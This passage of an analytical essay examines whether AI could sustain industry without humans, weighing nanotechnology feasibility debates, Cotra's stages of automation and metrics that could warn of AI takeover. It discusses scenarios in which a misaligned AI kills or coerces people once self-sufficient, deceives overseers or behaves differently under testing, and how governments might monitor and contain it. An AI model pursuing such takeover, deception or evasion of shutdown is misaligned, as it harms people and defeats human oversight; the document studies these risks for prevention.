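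Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what they could make. Known enzymes work in water, and although living things make many materials, they can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. An assembler that worked in water would have the same limits, and one that worked dry would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

Drexler answered that his factory would be mechanical. He said its arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by bringing molecules together at the right place and angle, and that it could handle errors as ordinary factories do, with computers and spare capacity. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction. He thought this method could reliably make very few products.

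An article the following year in The New Atlantis claimed that no scientific case against Drexler had held up. That is fair for Smalley's argument about fingers, which attacked a design that wasn't Drexler's. Smalley also hadn't shown that the dry chemistry Drexler needed was impossible, but Drexler couldn't point to a working example of it. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

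### What happened when people tried diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, planned to build its machines from diamond-like materials because these are strong and stiff. It hoped to assemble complex structures on a large scale by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the project's progress in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023).

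The researchers began with a very small task, placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool tip would carry the pair down, bond it to the surface and pull away. In one of their simulations, a tip containing germanium pulled the atoms off four times out of five, and a silicon one did so every time. Tips that touched each other could also fuse and become useless. A later paper reported that the germanium tip worked every time in a better simulation, but titotal found this hard to believe.

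Only one team in the project did experiments. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and got just a few blurry images of its surface. Since they couldn't see the atoms clearly, they couldn't have told whether they had placed any. They moved to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch with a tool tip. As far as titotal could tell, the diamond work ended in the early 2010s.

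Moriarty told titotal that in the 33 years since IBM researchers first arranged single atoms, nobody had built even a crude three-dimensional structure that way. Titotal guessed that at the current pace, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

This is strong evidence that diamond nanofactories are hard to build and weaker evidence that they are impossible. The project was small and had less money than its researchers wanted, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes investment in the field as relatively low. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) complain in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* that much of the literature is old and speculative. The failure of diamond also doesn't rule out other materials. titotal was more encouraging about DNA, which researchers have folded into boxes and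 other shapes. One team has used a DNA device against tumours in mice.

### How many experiments would an AI need?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied to titotal that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years, not how fast human research was moving.

| | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond-based nanofactory is possible in principle | About 80% | 0–10% |
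| Some self-copying machine more impressive than ordinary life is possible | About 95% | Above 95% |

They agree on the second row, although Kokotajlo had a much more powerful machine in mind. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50%, which he called a wild guess, and the chance that it will be made of diamond at 5%. Even with a million cooperating superintelligences, titotal guessed that it would take more than a few years. They therefore disagree mainly about how much an AI could work out by thinking.

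*AGI Ruin* accepts that an AI couldn't go through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expects it to need far fewer, because he thinks much more intelligent systems could learn from much less evidence. In theory, each yes-or-no result can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so forty perfectly chosen experiments could pick out one design from a trillion. But to choose those experiments, the AI would have to predict the result for each design. The equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly for anything complicated, and titotal notes that good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

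A simple calculation shows why the experiments matter so much. Suppose the work would take people 60 years, a share *e* of that time goes on experiments that an AI can't hurry, and the AI does everything else *s* times as fast. The work then takes

60 × (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*) years.

If an AI did everything except the experiments 1,000 times faster, a 60-year project would take about eight months if experiments made up 1% of the original time, six years if they made up 10%, and 30 years if they made up half. Making the AI another thousand times faster would hardly change the last two figures. Running many experiments at once would help more, but the AI would need the laboratories to do it.

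Recent results in biology give the pessimists some support. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the folded shapes of many proteins on ordinary AI hardware. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could do this without planet-sized computers. Other researchers have since used AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognized work on both structure prediction and protein design.

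AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that people had spent decades measuring. No such archive exists for nanofactories. Protein designers still have to test their designs, because many don't work. A protein is also a very small part of a cell, and when researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped a bacterium down to 473 genes in 2016, they didn't know what 149 of them did.

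Automated laboratories can shorten experiments. In 2023, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists disputed whether the materials were new and whether the software had identified them correctly. Robots can mix and heat powders faster than people, but working out what went wrong in an experiment is harder, and people still supply and repair the equipment.

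Lee expects that enough clever AIs would probably "figure something out", but he thinks it might take a different paradigm and decades of development. He compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways but we are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch. Cotra doesn't think anyone can assign a very low probability to a quick route to nanobots. In a passage Epoch AI quotes, she expects molecular nanotechnology or something equally dramatic within a year or two of vast numbers of superhuman AIs starting work.

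Neither "decades" nor "a year or two" is based on a detailed estimate. Epoch AI says that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become, but almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies would be for them. It proposes choosing one technology, defining it exactly, specifying the AIs' abilities, number and equipment, and then estimating the time and resources they would need. The only public example it could think of was Binder's work on energy. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double in a matter of weeks.

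Such estimates wouldn't require anyone to predict a superintelligence's ideas. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, then more intelligent ones could too. Epoch AI notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, though it admits that it chose examples of predictions that came true. Predictions of when nanotechnology would arrive have a worse record. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010.

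### Could tiny machines run an AI?

Smalley's point about water matters most here. A bacterium can copy itself from simple chemicals, but it can't make a silicon wafer or copper wiring, so a vat of engineered bacteria would not replace a single accelerator. It might help with other things, such as fuel. Yeast already makes alcohol that a generator can burn, but something would still have to feed the yeast, distil the alcohol and change the generator's oil.

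Brains show that living cells can compute, and a human brain does so on about 20 watts. But an AI model is a long list of numbers that chips use in calculations, and nobody knows how to transfer one into living tissue. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* says flatly that AI computations can't move into biological material, but gives no calculation to support this. Cotra suggests that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, but only after a long period of growth and new science.

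Engineered organisms could also serve as the AI's bodies. Because living tissue repairs itself, they might avoid the wear that worries Lee in robots. They would still need hands that could service a pump, and the AI would need a way to direct them. Large animals also grow far more slowly than flies, and an AI that used them as workers would still have to run the chip industry.

A dry nanofactory of Drexler's kind would be much more useful, because he expected it to handle metals and semiconductors as well as carbon. If the nanofactory could make chips, solar panels and copies of itself, an AI would still need its own industry, but it might be able to start with one desktop machine, some panels to power it and a supply of simple chemicals.

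## Does the spread of automation warn of takeover risk?

The number of jobs that only people can do should fall before an AI could manage without people. If an AI that wants a future must be able to run its own industry before it kills everyone, that number might serve as a leading indicator of takeover risk. But it is useful only if it changes early enough for people to act, and if they can use it to distinguish a coming disaster from an ordinary industrial boom.

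### Cotra's three stages of automation

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides automation into stages according to how much a sector's output would fall if all its people left. Farming output today would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle, and everyone would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000. She thinks yields would also drop by well over 90% without machines. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

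A sector reaches adequacy when machines can just barely produce something by themselves. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person working with a chess program can now do no better than accept every move it chooses.

The table applies these stages to a wheat farm that normally harvests 100 tonnes. The figures are invented.

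| Stage | Harvest if the people leave | Harvest if the AIs leave |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 tonnes | About 100 tonnes |
| Adequacy | 5 tonnes | 85 tonnes |
| Parity | 50 tonnes | 49 tonnes |
| Supremacy | 105 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

At adequacy, driverless tractors sow the fields and robots clear a few of the jammed seed drills, but faults that no robot can fix ruin most of the crop. At parity, the robots do the routine work well, though people are still better at some important jobs, such as repairing a flooded drain. At supremacy, the farm does better without people because checking with them wastes time and feeding them costs money.

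Cotra expects AI research and AI production to set the pace for all other domains. Production covers chips, fabs, fab equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She thinks research is very close to adequacy and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already got there. She expects parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control. Lee expects that step to take decades.

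An AI planning a strike might need only enough production to sustain itself. Suppose the industry normally makes a million accelerators a year, each lasting five years, and would lose 95% of its output without people. The remaining 50,000 a year would maintain a stock of 250,000. That drop would be a catastrophe for a chip company, but a large AI population could run on those accelerators if the machines could also replace their own power stations, robots and factory equipment. The danger could therefore begin while the industry still seemed heavily dependent on people.

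### What people could count

Scores on AI tests are a weak guide to how much work machines have taken over. Epoch AI cites GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after the test's release, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Direct measurements of how much work has been automated should be more informative.

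| Measurement | Possible data sources | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to sustain a given amount of AI computing | Employment statistics, input-output tables, surveys of suppliers | Having a job is different from being irreplaceable |
| Staff per fab and per megawatt | Company reports, planning applications | Contractors and suppliers |
| Humanoid output and working life | Market research, makers' repair records | Many robots do no useful work, and repair records are usually private |
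| Hours a plant runs untouched | Plant logs, inspections | People may have prepared the run |
| Share of robots made by robots | Factory audits | Parts and materials that people made |

In her debate with Lee, Cotra wants a map of the production chain that shows how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". She would then track how the number of people still needed shrinks over time.

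If the number of people needed started at 45 million, the rough total reached earlier, and halved every year, it would fall to a million in about five and a half years and to 1,000 in about fifteen and a half, which would give a long warning. But the count has to be for a fixed amount of computing, because if each accelerator needed half as many people but there were twice as many accelerators, total employment would stay the same and the change would not appear in national statistics.

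People can also keep their jobs when they no longer influence decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI's output without enough scrutiny. A control room would count as fully staffed even if the ten people in it approved whatever the AI suggested.

Staffing figures for single sites are easier to get, but a company can halve its figure by paying a contractor to do the same repairs. Counting all hours worked on the site, regardless of employer, would fix that but would still leave out the work of making the spare parts.

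Even the number of humanoid robots is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America projects shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, around twice the forecasts from Counterpoint and IDC given earlier. The size of the robot workforce depends just as much on how long each robot lasts. Steady output of 1.2 million a year would sustain 1.2 million robots if each lasted a year, and 6 million if each lasted five. State of AI, an investor-run site, recommends tracking whether customers keep using robots after a pilot, how often people have to intervene and how much maintenance the robots need. Those figures would be much more useful than sales for judging takeover risk.

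The longest time a plant has run without human intervention would be more informative if inspectors also recorded the work people did to prepare for it. Public holidays and strikes could provide some tests at little extra cost. A government could also pay a few plants to keep their staff out for a month.

The share of robots made by robots could be very misleading. If machines did 95% of the assembly and people made all the chips, the share would be 95% by one definition, yet the robots couldn't reproduce without people. A better measure would be the human labour in each robot, including the labour in its parts. Binder's method of tracing purchases between industries could be used to estimate it.

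### What forecasters expect from robots

Denain and Rivière launched a series of robotics questions with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The table shows mid-October 2026 values for robotics questions that Rivière posted there.

| Question | Current estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
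| When will they build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When will general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will an organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 5.26 | 15 |
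| How many criteria for wide use of robots in US homes will be met before 2033? | 3.71 | 18 |
| What is the most drone deliveries in any one year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| Will armed forces deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 |

None of these questions is about when AI could survive without people. The one about building a computer comes closest, because it involves fitting small parts together, much as repairing a server does. In June 2026, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, six months earlier than it had been about four months before. With so few forecasters, a handful of new ones could have caused most of that change.

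The house question may matter more for industry as a whole, because construction is a large part of Binder's fastest-growing machine economy and a building site is much less orderly than a workbench. But a robot that can build one house may still be too slow or fragile to build a power station.

In July 2026, a larger group of 112 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030. But price and ability don't determine how many robots there will be. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a forecast of jobs in manual work, Rivière points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots".

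### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might exist within five. She writes that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep living and growing for centuries. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra's forecast relies on companies automating software and physical production at the same time, and on AI becoming much more intelligent overall. Lee bases his on the slow spread of delivery robots and self-driving cars, and on how much capital physical industry needs. He also thinks the human body might have advantages that steel and plastic can't match without radically different technology.

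Waiting would be a slow way to find out who is right. Suppose the two forecasts start out equally plausible, and ten years pass without self-sufficient AI. The chance of that outcome is about 50% under Cotra's forecast and about 95% under Lee's, if his 10% is spread evenly over the 20 years. The odds would then be only about two to one in Lee's favour. If self-sufficient AI did arrive in that time, the odds would be about ten to one in Cotra's favour, but by then the warning would be of little use.

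Cotra and Lee both named earlier signs that would change their minds. Both would watch how much humanoid robots improve and how many of them companies make. Cotra would also like a graph of progress in robot hands, and wants to know whether somebody could build a great hand for $100 million or whether nobody knows how. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as evidence that he was wrong, even if they weren't very good.

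The sign that Cotra is wrong hasn't appeared so far. Models such as π0.7 and Helix 2.5 can do more in unfamiliar places than their predecessors. The sign that Lee is wrong is harder to interpret, because humanoid shipments are rising rapidly but few of the robots go to factories. A robot that entertains visitors in a park is weak evidence against his view, because his main concern is the cost of keeping robots at work. A rise in the number of humanoids that factories keep after trials would be much stronger evidence.

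Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether humanoid robots are the right thing to watch. Lee, who expects specialised machines to keep needing people, calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine". Cotra would count any machine that takes over part of the production chain as progress towards self-sufficiency. If specialised machines replaced nearly all the staff in chip plants while companies made few humanoids, she would see such progress and he wouldn't.

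Counting the people still needed would help with this disagreement, but it wouldn't be enough. A chain that needs 10,000 people for one simple job could be much closer to self-sufficiency than one that needs 1,000 people for 1,000 different repairs, since one new machine might replace all 10,000. Anyone mapping the chain should therefore also count the different tasks that no machine can yet do. An AI that killed everyone would need that number to be zero, or a way to avoid the remaining tasks.

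### How the warning could come too late

The AI might not need much automation before it attacked. If it could rebuild from a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen capable robots, the danger would not show up in national averages of automation. Adding even 10,000 humanoids to the world's 5 million industrial robots would raise the total by only 0.2%. Inspectors would learn more from the most automated sites than from the average one, especially any site where the same AI controlled computing, power and robots.

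Progress could also be sudden. Suppose companies had installed a million humanoids for simple carrying work, and a new control model then enabled them to repair pumps. The number of people needed could fall sharply within weeks, with no new factory for anyone to notice. Inspectors could check for this in advance by asking skilled teleoperators to do a plant's repairs through the robots already there. If the teleoperators succeeded, the robots would need only better software to do the repairs themselves, whereas failure would probably mean the plant needed better robot hardware first.

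An AI that used human labour could take over while the level of automation still looked reassuring. Counting the people an AI would still need would help only if somebody had decided beforehand which number was dangerous. A threshold of zero would miss the period when an AI could manage with a thousand people it had coerced or deceived.

People could also lose control gradually, without any attack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which many AI systems displace human workers until people can't afford what they need to survive. Nobody has to intend this, and no single event marks when it becomes a catastrophe. Automation statistics would show the change clearly, but the harm would begin well before AI could replace every essential worker.

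If an AI used biology or nanotechnology to replace human workers, automation statistics could barely change beforehand. Fabs and mines might still be full of people while the AI directed laboratory work on machines that could replace them. Figures for humanoid robot production would not show how that work was going.

### Why automation alone would raise false alarms

Companies will probably automate whether or not AI is safe, because automation is profitable in both cases. Suppose there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will be misaligned and willing to kill everyone once it could survive alone. Suppose also that industry reaches adequacy in 90% of cases where AI is dangerous and in 80% of cases where it isn't. Seeing industry reach adequacy would then raise the probability that AI is dangerous from 5% to only about 5.6%.

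The spread of automation is more useful for ruling out an attempt to kill everyone than for warning of one. If the optimists' argument is right and people still do thousands of essential jobs that no machine can do, an AI that understands its position has a strong reason not to kill them all yet. That reason wouldn't deter an AI whose goals don't depend on its survival, or one that overestimates what its robots can do.

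Ownership should affect how seriously people take the warning, but having many owners helps little if they all use the same AI. Governments could therefore track the smallest number of AI systems that would have to cooperate to keep production going without people.

### RAND's conditions and signs in AI behaviour

Of the four conditions in RAND's extinction report, measurements of industry would help to show whether an AI could carry on without people, and partly whether it could control the physical systems it needed. They would not show whether it had extinction as a goal or could deceive people for long enough. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail to cause extinction, so a government could use them as a checklist.

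RAND's survival condition is also easier to meet than Cotra's test, because the AI has to keep operating only until the last humans are dead. A government worried about RAND's scenarios would therefore need to act at a lower level of automation, perhaps when machines could keep a power station and a data centre running for a few years.

RAND researchers have also derived three risk indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems, in *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Such models seem well suited to studying self-sufficiency, which depends on whether machines can multiply faster than they wear out.

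Others look for warnings in how AI systems behave. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) groups 13 aspects of behaviour under three factors: the ability to act autonomously, motives such as self-preservation, and behaviours that weaken control, such as deception or deliberately doing badly on tests. The paper argues that researchers need to know which combinations matter, because any one sign could be a failure specific to one test.

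An AI's behaviour can reveal something about its aims, unlike a count of factory workers, but behaviour is easier to fake. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), warns that models may act differently in tests than in use. An AI would find it much harder to disguise whether a chip plant is staffed. The two kinds of evidence are therefore most useful together. Signs of deception in a model should worry people more if the same model runs an industry that barely needs human workers.

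### What a government could do with a warning

Governments haven't agreed on when to act. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend shared detection criteria, tracking of computing resources, and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. They also suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report risks and incidents.

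Regulators could collect data on automation under existing rules. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. As part of that assessment, a regulator could ask how many people a company's AI systems depend on. It could also ask the operators of large data centres whether people on site could switch everything off by hand.

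Governments would need to set the thresholds before anyone reached them. For example, a government could require outside inspections once AI production needed fewer than a million people, and test its shutdown plans well before the number fell to 10,000. Those figures would be arbitrary until somebody mapped the production chain, but debating them in advance would be easier than waiting until an AI company asked permission to remove its last technicians.

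A government could also require that people keep doing some essential jobs, so that no AI could manage without them. This policy follows from the optimists' argument, but it would protect people only if machines couldn't learn those jobs. For example, requiring a person to operate a switch would achieve little if a nearby robot could operate it instead.

Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare fast, flexible ways to contain an AI and to practise their plans for raising an alarm. They warn that containment may fail if the AI already controls significant resources when the risk is detected. An automated industry is such a resource, so governments would need working containment plans before the indicator reached its most alarming values.

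*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI, goes further. It urges the United States to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every future it considers except the one with an off switch and a halt. Vermeer, writing in *Scientific American*, rejects shutting AI down over a highly uncertain danger because people greatly value AI's benefits. He prefers measures that would help in any case, such as AI safety research and better monitoring for pandemics.

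A government that hasn't chosen between these positions could still build the means to stop an AI system without deciding to use them. This would be easier to do early. Once the same AI systems ran hospitals, food deliveries and the electricity grid, switching them off could kill many people, and officials would need much stronger evidence before doing it.
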